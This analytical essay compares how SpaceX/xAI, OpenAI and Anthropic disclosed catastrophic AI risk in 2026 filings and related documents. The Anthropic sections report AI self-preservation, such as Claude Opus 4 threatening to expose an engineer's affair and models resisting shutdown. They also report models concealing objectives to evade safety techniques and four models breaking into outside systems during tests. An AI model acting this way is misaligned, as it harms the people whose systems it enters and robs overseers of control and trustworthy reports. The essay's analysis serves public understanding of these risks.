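Much of what SpaceX writes about AI in general could have come from another company's 10-K. Like Alphabet, SpaceX says it may not resolve all problems with its AI "before they arise". Like Microsoft in 2018, it warns about "inappropriate or controversial data practices". Like Meta, it says it may have no insight into, or control over, what other people do with its technology, which could include threatening people's safety "on- or offline". These similarities make the general passages poor evidence of what anyone at xAI believes.

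SpaceX says that third parties "have in the past used, and may in the future use" its AI for improper purposes. The list that follows includes cyberattacks, but also defamation, copyright infringement and bias, so an investor can't tell whether anyone has used Grok in a cyberattack.

SpaceX begins its risk factors section by stating that the risk factors "reflect our beliefs and opinions" about what could materially harm the company. It adds that any past events it mentions are only examples, and that it makes no claim about whether a risk has already materialised. Lawyers recommended this kind of disclaimer after the Google+ ruling. The disclaimer makes SpaceX's choice between "may" and "has" less informative.

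In its filing, SpaceX uses the term "AI deception" once, in a long list of risks, between "sycophancy" (a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users) and "consumer protection". It does not explain whether it means models that mislead the people who test or oversee them, which is how safety researchers use "deception", or companies that mislead their customers, which is how consumer lawyers use it.

SpaceX comes closest to discussing catastrophic risk when it lists laws that could affect its AI business. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) noted in May that these include New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act and California's law on frontier AI. The California law, in force since January 2026, deals with incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, including those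 in which a model helps someone make a biological or nuclear weapon or evades its developer's control. SpaceX's risk factors omit these dangers, and warn instead that such laws could raise its costs, delay new systems and force it to restrict its "less constrained modes".

SpaceX also warns of possible unrest or government restrictions on AI if people come to see the technology as "significantly disruptive to society". This warning is about public opinion and would make sense even if everyone at SpaceX thought the public was wrong.

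### Deaths from rockets

SpaceX's lawyers were willing to write in the risk factors that explosions and falling debris could kill people on the ground. The risk factors also contain the phrase "loss of control", but it refers to a spacecraft returning over populated land. The weapons they mention are anti-satellite weapons, which some foreign governments have discussed using against Starlink.

SpaceX also warns that a cyberattack could disable many of its satellites and set off a chain of collisions, which could make its orbits, and possibly others, unusable for a long time. No such disaster has ever happened, so SpaceX is evidently willing to warn investors about a risk even if the warning sounds alarmist.

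One reason for the difference may be that a chain of collisions would obviously harm SpaceX by destroying its own satellites, while a disaster caused with Grok's help would harm it mainly through lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. SpaceX also has long experience of rocket accidents but no comparable history of AI disasters. The Federal Aviation Administration classed several Starship test flights as mishaps, including the twelfth, and made SpaceX investigate before it could fly again.

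| Harm | SpaceX's warning to investors | Situation when it filed on 3 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images | Names two modes of Grok and two regulators; mentions class actions | Investigations, lawsuits and lost access to some markets |
| Copyright infringement in training | "currently a defendant" | Lawsuits under way |
| Deaths from rockets | Explosions, debris and loss of control | Failed launches and official investigations |
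| Collisions that make orbits unusable | Describes how a cyberattack could start them | Had never happened |
| Cyberattacks with Grok's help | One item in a long list of improper uses | SpaceX does not say whether any have occurred |
| Biological weapons | No mention | xAI's safety framework covers them |
| AI that escapes human control | No mention | xAI's safety framework covers it |

The table supports the idea that lawsuits and investigations lead to specific warnings. The warning about orbital collisions is an exception, so SpaceX can evidently describe a disaster in detail before it happens.

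### xAI's safety framework and Elon Musk's estimates

xAI has written about both of the missing dangers elsewhere. The safety framework it published in August 2025 has one part on malicious use, including chemical and biological weapons, and another on loss of control. For malicious use, xAI set itself the target that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests in its tests. For loss of control, it relied on a test of how often a model lies under pressure, and set the limit at one time in two.

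These standards are weak. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass the second, and even a model that was honest in that test could be dangerous. But readers of the framework at least learn that xAI considers it possible that Grok could help someone make a biological weapon, which investors would not learn from the risk factors alone.

The gap between the filing and what Elon Musk has said in public is larger. At a conference in March 2024, he said he probably agreed with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. On Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025, he put the chance of annihilation at 20%. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive and chairman, so he had to sign the S-1. According to the June amendment, he would hold about 82% of the votes after the share sale.

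At the offering price of $135, a 10% to 20% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $13.50 to $27 a share, while SpaceX's entire litigation provision is about four cents a share. Musk's estimates cover AI from all developers and have no clear time limit, so they do not show how dangerous he thinks Grok is. He may also be less careful with numbers on a podcast than in court. But shareholders would lose their money no matter who built the AI, and SpaceX states that the risk factors reflect its own beliefs about what could materially harm it.

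This mismatch is more serious than Alphabet's, because Musk has given a number and controls the company. It probably does not create much legal risk, since his estimates were so widely reported that SpaceX could argue investors already knew about them. But Musk's interviews are a better source than the risk factors for what SpaceX's leaders believe about catastrophic risk.

The views of xAI's technical staff are harder to establish. On 9 June, three days before the shares began trading, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued the company and SpaceX in California. Kim, who now heads an AI safety think tank, alleges that xAI fired him for raising concerns about the risks AI poses to humanity, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026). Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports that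 he claims to have repeatedly warned company leaders about discrimination, misinformation and the possible misuse of Grok to develop dangerous weapons.

These are allegations, and Kim has a financial interest in proving them. If the case produces emails that support him, they would show that someone inside xAI had told its leaders about a danger that SpaceX then left out of its risk factors. They would also help establish when the concern arose, which is often impossible to tell from former employees' public statements. SpaceX filed its final prospectus on 12 June, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026). If a warning about weapons first appears there or in a later 10-Q, the lawsuit would be a more likely cause than a change of mind.

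### What investors and safety groups wanted to know

The investors who complained about SpaceX's disclosures were mostly concerned with other matters. On 16 June, SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds linked to trade unions, wrote to the SEC about omissions from SpaceX's June amendment. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SOC objected that SpaceX had not disclosed the departure of most of xAI's co-founders between February and late March. SpaceX had also omitted a post in which Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC argued that these events should have made the company check whether xAI's assets had lost value. SOC owns no SpaceX shares and had already warned investors about buying them.

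SOC did not raise AI safety, but its complaint helps show how frank SpaceX is about xAI. In its risk factors, SpaceX acknowledges "changes in personnel", then says its AI initiatives may experience "leadership turnover, employee attrition" and other problems. By June, most of xAI's founders had left. Facebook got into trouble for a similar warning. If SpaceX is this vague about departures that anyone could read about in the news, its risk factors are unlikely to reveal a safety problem that only insiders know about.

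Safety advocates asked for different information. In a letter described by WIRED, the advocacy group Encode and other signatories say xAI should be required to publish a safety and governance plan if it continues to develop frontier models. They say xAI has fallen behind the rest of the industry, for example in publishing detailed plans to stop people using its models for cyberattacks. xAI does have a safety framework, so their complaint seems to be about its quality.

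The letter also lists incidents that the signatories think deserve more scrutiny, including the flood of sexualised images and an episode in which Grok brought up "white genocide" unprompted. In May 2025, xAI blamed the "white genocide" episode on an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. That episode is arguably more relevant to loss of control than the images are, because it suggests that one person could alter the behaviour of a widely used AI system without the company's approval. But it seems to have led to far fewer lawsuits and investigations, and SpaceX does not describe it in its risk factors.

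SpaceX's shareholders will find it difficult to get more information. At many companies, shareholders can propose a vote at the annual meeting on whether the company should report on a subject such as AI safety. SpaceX's bylaws allow this only if the proposers have held at least 3% of the voting shares for six months, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Shareholders also need 3% of the outstanding shares to sue directors on the company's behalf. The Council of Institutional Investors complained in a letter to SpaceX that people who bought the shares would have "little or no voice" in how the company is run (CII, 2026).

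SpaceX says the Texas Business Court can hear claims under the Exchange Act even though it is a state court, but concedes that this position is "untested". A shareholder could go to arbitration only after another court had made a final decision not to transfer the case to Texas. A dispute over what SpaceX said about AI could therefore begin with years of argument about who should decide it.

### OpenAI's document for private investors

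In March 2026, CNBC described a document for people considering a private investment in OpenAI, which included a long section on risks. The risks included OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for money and computing power, its dependence on a small number of chip suppliers, and the many lawsuits against it. By then, authors and publishers had sued OpenAI over copyright, families had sued over the suicides of people who used ChatGPT, and Musk had sued over its conversion into a more conventional business.

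OpenAI has less legal reason to be complete in such a document than in an S-1. Section 11 does not apply, because there is no registration statement. A related provision of the Securities Act makes sellers liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, but the Supreme Court limited it to public offerings in *Gustafson v. Alloyd* (1995). Investors would therefore rely mainly on Rule 10b-5, under which a company is not liable for an honest mistake. They could also sue for fraud under state law or for breach of contract.

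Item 105 does not apply either. When a company sells shares privately to wealthy individuals and institutions, the SEC generally does not require specific disclosures. OpenAI could therefore leave out catastrophic risk, as long as the omission did not make something else in the document misleading. Companies still include risk sections because investors expect them and because a clear warning makes it harder for a buyer to claim later that the company deceived them.

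Large private investors also have other ways to learn about risk. Before investing billions of dollars, a fund can question executives, send its own experts or refuse to sign until it gets an answer, so it may know more about OpenAI's safety problems than the document reveals. The public has to depend on leaks and on what journalists choose to report from them.

Press reports on the document do not mention extinction, biological weapons or loss of control, but this is only weak evidence that OpenAI left them out. A financial journalist with limited space would lead with Microsoft, and might skip a paragraph on catastrophic risk that resembled what OpenAI had been publishing for years. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction.

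When OpenAI still limited investors' profits, it warned them on its website that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". This wording is unlikely to be boilerplate copied from a competitor, and it suggests that OpenAI's leaders seriously believed their technology could transform the economy. However, the warning is about what might happen if they succeeded, and it does not mention a catastrophe.

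The confidential S-1 that OpenAI announced in June could be more revealing than either text. If OpenAI goes public, anyone who has the March document can compare it with the published drafts and see what the company added once it faced liability under Section 11.

### The word "safely" in OpenAI's tax filing

OpenAI's nonprofit parent also has to describe its mission on Form 990, the annual return that American charities file with the Internal Revenue Service. An officer signs the form under penalty of perjury, and the public can read it. On the form for 2023, the nonprofit described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". On the form for 2024, filed in November 2025, it described its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

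The new sentence omitted the word "safely" and the phrase about financial return. The timing looks bad, because OpenAI had just restructured in a way that made it easier to raise money from investors. But the new wording closely follows the mission in OpenAI's 2018 charter, so someone may simply have replaced an old description with the official one.

OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission description does not show that anyone was afraid to sign a form containing it, because OpenAI could have kept the word at almost no legal risk. A charity that lies about its income on Form 990 can be prosecuted, since investigators can compare the form with its accounts, but it would be very hard to prove that a one-sentence description of a mission was false.

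In October 2025, however, as part of its restructuring, OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general that directors of its for-profit company would consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. The attorney general can enforce that agreement, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's safety obligations than one word on a tax form.

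## What did Anthropic's prospectus say about catastrophic risk?

Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company had raised this concern. It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had tried to resist shutdown, and that its models had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests and shown abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX put nothing comparable in their AI risk factors. Anthropic did not say how likely a catastrophe was, although its chief executive and its head of alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) had both given figures in public.

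The risk factors in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company revised in November, begin on page 26. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that they fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, while SpaceX's filled 38 of more than 250. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives the section's length as 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta when it went public. The length is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe, because much of the section covers ordinary commercial matters, such as hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments, a legal fight with the Pentagon, and reliance on a few big customers.

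### The sentence about existential risk

In its best-known sentence, the prospectus says concerns have been raised "both within our organization" and by outside researchers, regulators and others that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" could endanger humanity without proper safeguards, oversight and security. The concern applies especially if people misused or weaponised the systems, if the systems were replicated, or if they had a lot of autonomy. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence in full.

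Anthropic states as fact only that people have raised concerns. That would be true if a single employee had done so, and a court could not easily find it false. Anthropic describes the danger as a conditional possibility and attributes it to advanced AI in general, not to Claude, its own family of models. It doesn't say whether its management shares the concerns. In contrast, it presents the benefits as its own belief: "We believe this abundance of AI will rapidly transform every sector".

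Carpenter (2026), in *AI's exciting investment opportunity*, quotes a nearby, bolder sentence from Anthropic: "these risks will increase as AI systems substantially automate AI research and development". Companies rarely write "will" in a risk factor. If "these risks" include the existential ones, as Carpenter assumes, Anthropic has told investors that the danger to humanity will grow because of something it is trying to do. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes automating AI research as the company's core business plan, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

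Anthropic also comes close to describing loss of control. It warns that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", because of misalignment, badly specified objectives or self-preserving behaviour. It doesn't say whom these actions might harm, but in a passage that Ortutay quotes, it says a serious incident with any developer's AI could cause a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt Anthropic's business.

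### AI that helps to build and test AI

Some of the most informative passages concern Anthropic's use of its own models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company as saying that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, "including our safety research". Both are statements of fact, though Anthropic gives no percentage there. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had separately proposed public measures of how much AI research is done by AI, with a snapshot of the company's own figures.

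Anthropic words the danger that follows as a possibility. A misaligned model could undermine the safety research it was doing, or introduce vulnerabilities into Anthropic's systems or the training of later models. This could result in models "operating outside of our intended controls". *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a related warning from page 28 that a flaw in today's models could pass into the next ones, "compounding across successive versions of Claude models" in ways that are hard to detect. Anthropic adds that it might not notice a sharp acceleration in its own progress until afterwards.

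Detecting such problems may also become harder. According to Nolan, Anthropic says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". Mills reports that Anthropic also warns the models could work too fast for human reviewers to follow. The first warning makes good test results less reassuring, because a model that misbehaves less often in tests may have improved or may have learned to hide its behaviour. Anthropic had a commercial reason to leave this out, since it sells itself to business customers as the careful developer.

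The company also admits that its success depends on having the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The version Ortutay quotes lists the consequences as safety incidents, regulatory action and damage to Anthropic's reputation and business.

These passages are too specific for most companies to copy, but others are generic. On page 29, Anthropic warns that "AI algorithms may be flawed", which is word for word what Microsoft told its investors in 2018.

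### What the models have already done

Anthropic switches from "may" to "has" when it describes models' past behaviour. It says that models, "including our own", have shown "unexpected strategic or self-preserving behaviors, including attempts to resist shutdown". It says they have also concealed information and produced text that "could be interpreted as coercive, deceptive, or manipulative", which Mills describes as resembling blackmail.

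In the best-known example, a fictional test that Anthropic reported in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The S-1's wording is milder than this example, since a threat to expose someone's affair is coercive under any normal interpretation. The phrase "Models, including our own" also indicates that competitors' models have the same problem, which is true and helps Anthropic's image.

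The prospectus is more specific about four Anthropic models that gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more login details, changed settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Almost nothing else in the safety passages describes events that affected people or organisations outside the company.

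The incidents were already public by October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Its search had missed some transcripts, and in August it found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

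Mills reports that Anthropic also told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Under Section 11, that reassurance carries more legal risk than the warnings around it. But it is carefully limited to what Anthropic found, so it could be true even if such evidence exists. Anthropic's first search had overlooked a whole incident.

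### Weapons, cyberattacks and insurance

ABC News quotes Anthropic as saying in its prospectus that its most capable models have demonstrated "capabilities that could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons, and that it expects the same of future models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had said only that it could not rule out such help.

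Anthropic concedes that its safeguards against misuse are "incomplete" and that people have circumvented them before. It does not say in the quoted passages whether anyone has already got dangerous help from Claude. According to Ortutay, Anthropic disclosed in September that it had blocked attempts to use its models for malicious activity, including research that could have led to biological weapons.

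The company says that "bad actors have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks using AI's capabilities", but it doesn't identify the attackers or say whose AI they used. It adds that misuse in biology "could result in even greater harm".

In discussing insurance, Anthropic gives investors a rough idea of how great the harm could be. It warns that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. Insurers absorbed roughly $140 billion in losses from natural disasters worldwide in 2024, so Anthropic must have something considerably larger in mind. Securities law may have prompted this disclosure, which a safety document would probably omit because an uninsured loss matters most to the company's owners.

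### Who would be harmed?

| Subject | Stated as fact | Stated as possibility | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | People inside and outside Anthropic have raised concerns | Advanced AI could endanger humanity | Humanity |
| Autonomous action | AI is becoming more autonomous | AI could do harm "at scale" | Unspecified, then the business |
| AI research by AI | Models write code and do safety research | They could corrupt that work | Anthropic and its control of its models |
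| Measuring alignment | Models evade some safety techniques better | Measurement may get worse | Unspecified |
| Behaviour resembling blackmail | Models have shown it | They may do so again | Unspecified |
| Unauthorised access | Four models gained it | | Outside organisations and an individual |
| Cyber misuse | Attackers have used AI | Safeguards may fail again | Victims of attacks, and the business |
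| Biological misuse | Models have shown useful abilities | Attackers could use them | The public, and the business |
| Insurance | | Insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe | The business |
| Capabilities outrunning safeguards | | Safety measures may fall behind | The business |

The prospectus states as fact what models can do or have done, and presents all of the worst outcomes as possibilities. Courts have encouraged this division by penalising companies that describe past events as hypothetical. The division would look much the same whether Anthropic's leaders thought a catastrophe was likely or very unlikely.

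Anthropic writes most freely about harm to the public outside the risk factors, where Item 105 does not require it to explain the effect on the company. In a passage Carpenter found on page 186, Anthropic warns that misaligned systems could "corrupt institutional decision-making or cause large-scale harm" through actions that their users and operators cannot see or understand, and that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that destabilise international politics. Almost the same passage appears on page 7, under a heading about safety and ethics. Section 11 also covers these pages, so a reader who searched only the risk factors would miss some of the strongest statements Anthropic made under legal liability.

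Anthropic's legal form may help to explain the prospectus's statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", which gives it more reason than an ordinary company to discuss humanity in a prospectus.

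### What insiders had said by then

Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. When Amodei gave that range in a 2023 podcast, he was referring to the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation, which is broader than extinction. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023 (quoted in The Irish Times, *'Humanity needs to wake up' to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief*, 2026). He also rejected "doomerism" and expressed a deep belief in humanity's ability to prevail.

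His statements in September 2026 are hard to reconcile. Ortutay reports that he warned that in six months to a year, an AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet. But when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether AI could kill all humans, he replied that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), accused him of changing the subject. Some people might call a 10% chance "not all that high", but few would if it were their chance of dying on a flight.

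The researcher Jacob Coxon was blunter when he resigned from Anthropic in early September, writing that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He had joined earlier that year because of the company's reputation for safety, according to the website The State of AI. He told the Wall Street Journal that the work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. In his post, which Carpenter quotes, he said that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends.

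Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, soon agreed publicly that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% and said there was no plan yet for superintelligence. Fortune (2026) wrote that his quick reply showed how serious Coxon's warning was. His reply is also better evidence than the resignation, because he still worked at Anthropic and led the relevant research.

Anthropic's S-1 conveys part of what these people believe. It tells investors that some insiders think AI could cause extinction, that automated research makes AI more dangerous, and that safety work may not keep up. The phrase "within our organization" does not reveal that those insiders include the chief executive and the head of alignment.

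The S-1 also leaves out the probabilities, which Item 105 did not require the company to give. Amodei's range of 10% to 25% would be a poor basis for valuing Anthropic because it covers AI from every developer and has no clear deadline. If it were the chance of losing everything, the expected loss at the offering price of $83 would be $8.30 to $20.75 a share.

None of the passages that reporters quoted includes Hubinger's remark about the missing plan. This may be a more serious omission, because the remark concerns the current state of safety research. Saying that safety measures may fall behind suggests that adequate measures exist now or are on their way. If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, a shareholder's lawyer could argue that Anthropic, like Facebook, described an existing problem as hypothetical. Anthropic could reply that superintelligence does not exist yet and that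 Hubinger's views were public. No court has considered such an argument.

### Candid or evasive?

Most reporters were struck by how much Anthropic disclosed. Mills called the S-1 "an unusually candid warning" and its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of "Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity" Ahead of IPO* (2026) described the disclosures as "unusually exhaustive". An expert quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* said this was "not an ordinary technology risk". Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out, however, that companies commonly list a wide range of risks.

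Mowshowitz came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He wrote that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as prosaic, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". In his view, the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. He also thinks it understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which would be sensible to hide from investors who want profits.

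Mills compares Anthropic with other companies that have gone public, and by that standard the S-1 is remarkable. Mowshowitz compares the S-1 with what people at Anthropic say they believe. He is right about the sentence on existential risk, which omits who holds the concern and how strongly. His criticism applies less well to the passages on weapons, unauthorised access and measuring alignment, where Anthropic writes about "our models" and admits things that could put off customers.

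Other people thought the warnings were exaggerated. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) responded to the news with "Yawn" and put the risk to humanity at 0%. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that in September the British politician Darren Jones noted claims that such talk was "marketing hype" before share sales. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued that an AI agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out, and that such programs aren't necessarily dangerous. His description of how agents work is fair, but the four incidents show that such a program can break into real computers when its operators wrongly believe they have disconnected it from the internet.

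The charge that these warnings are marketing is harder to dismiss. Ortutay observes that AI's enormous risk and potential are in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. The company later raised about $81 billion, so the warnings evidently did not scare off investors. Marketing could explain the passage on existential risk, which makes the product sound powerful, but it is a poor explanation for the admission that Anthropic may become worse at telling whether its models are aligned.

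### What commentators expected in September

The week Coxon resigned, Semafor wondered in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how Anthropic's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini would handle catastrophic risk, and tried drafting the passage itself. It called "we might cause the end of civilization" a "doozy of a risk factor". The sentence in the prospectus is just as stark about the possible outcome, but it refers to concerned people and advanced AI systems where Semafor's version has "we".

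The State of AI predicted a different change. It argued that for years Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk with little consequence, and that doing so had helped set the company apart, whereas a risk factor is "a legal representation about what management believes could go wrong". Anthropic did repeat its warnings in a document for which it could be held liable, which suggests that its lawyers did not consider them empty talk. But in the most important sentence, it reported concerns that people had expressed and avoided stating what its management believed.

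Anthropic submitted its first confidential draft on 1 June, long before Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply. On 29 September, Reuters reported that an early version of the prospectus already contained the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That version had about 80 pages of risks, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026), about 13 fewer than the public one. The June draft should now be on EDGAR, so anyone can check whether it included the words "within our organization". If it did, neither the resignation nor the reply can have prompted them.

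## What did Anthropic change in its prospectus in November 2026?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety framework for AI speeding up AI research. Fifteen days earlier, the first public version of its S-1 had warned only that Anthropic might not notice a speed-up until afterwards. These edits are the closest so far to a direct test of whether filings follow what insiders believe, because METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had read Anthropic's private assessment of the same question and published its own conclusions that month. The result is mixed because Anthropic seems to have told investors about its decision before it told anyone else, but since at least August it had privately considered it plausible that its progress had already doubled in speed.

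### Two years of progress in one

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can meet the threshold for automated research in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company could build a model able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or its models could start improving twice as fast as they would without AI's help. To set that baseline rate, Anthropic considers both the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to the research and the fastest progress it has sustained without such help.

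A doubling in the pace of progress meets the threshold only if automation, rather than extra staff or chips, plausibly explains a substantial part of it and if the trend seems likely to lead to even more acceleration. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast is enough.

The doubling applies to progress in the models, which makes it a much bigger claim than saying that researchers get twice as much done. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model's capabilities depend on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the algorithms use that power. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. For the total to double from two to four while computing power still contributes one, the algorithms must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. Cotra's own estimate is two to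 three times.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI assistance doesn't give them more of it. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range becomes roughly four to nine times as much labour, and perhaps ten times by now, because researchers make the easy discoveries first.

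*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a similar figure from informal polls of Anthropic's staff. In October, their average estimate was that the best model available inside the company sped up their own work roughly twelvefold. METR considered the polls very loose evidence, since people are bad at judging how much a tool speeds them up.

METR describes the threshold as an early warning. A company can meet it without a catastrophe being likely, but if models improve twice as fast, testers have half as long to find each generation's problems. In a passage Zinner quotes from the prospectus, Anthropic comes close to describing loss of control. It warns that as Claude does more of the work, some processes could become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control".

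### Three versions of one warning

Anthropic wrote in its S-1 of 26 October that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until after it had happened. In its first amendment, on 2 November, it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards. The Google+ and Facebook rulings encourage this change from saying that something may happen to saying that it has happened.

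Anthropic also added a warning that its estimates and its expectations for future models indicated that the company "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

A week later, on 9 November, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, the company wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The card included a summary by METR (2026), which called the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR had formed that view by 23 September, before it finished a much wider investigation of Anthropic, and Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the summary.

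In its second amendment, filed on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on its current models' performance. It also cut a sentence from the previous version: "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." It didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and promised further reports.

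Zinner points out that the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted Anthropic's decisions on biological weapons and, tentatively, on misalignment, but objected to its decision that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered the research threshold, only days after METR estimated that progress had nearly doubled.

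Anthropic reported in the system card that its newest model fell short of the threshold, then disclosed in the prospectus amendment a day later that the company had met it anyway. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. This is the best example so far of a frontier developer putting an important judgement about AI risk in a filing before a voluntary document.

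The judgement is also unusually direct, because Anthropic states its own conclusion about the threshold, whereas its sentence on existential risk reports that people have raised concerns. The exact wording of 10 November is worth checking on EDGAR, since it comes from Zinner, who shares his byline with a bot. Rijo and Cotra independently quote the key phrase from 2 November.

Anthropic filed a third amendment on 17 November. The cover of *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists an offering of 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each. The registration statement took effect the next day. The press does not appear to have reported any further change to the passage on the threshold, but confirming that there was none would require comparing the second amendment with the third and with the final prospectus.

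### What Anthropic believed in August

The best evidence of what Anthropic believed before it filed is its August 2026 risk report, which has a public and a private version. The company published the report on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It covered models that existed by 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5, the strongest model then on sale, scored 50.3%.

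Anthropic had just rewritten the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new version among the changes to its policy, and Cotra dates the revised policy to July. METR had objected that Anthropic's argument in the previous report, from February, overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automated research, though METR agreed at the time that the risk was very low.

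In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had other causes, but believed its models had since become a key factor in keeping the pace up. In the private version, Anthropic was less sure that the speed-up from AI was below two. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted by Brinsa).

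METR read both the public and private versions. It calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, meaning that a company makes almost as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. The public version said "less than a factor of 2", which is true but would also fit 1.2. METR thought this wording understated the acceleration and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

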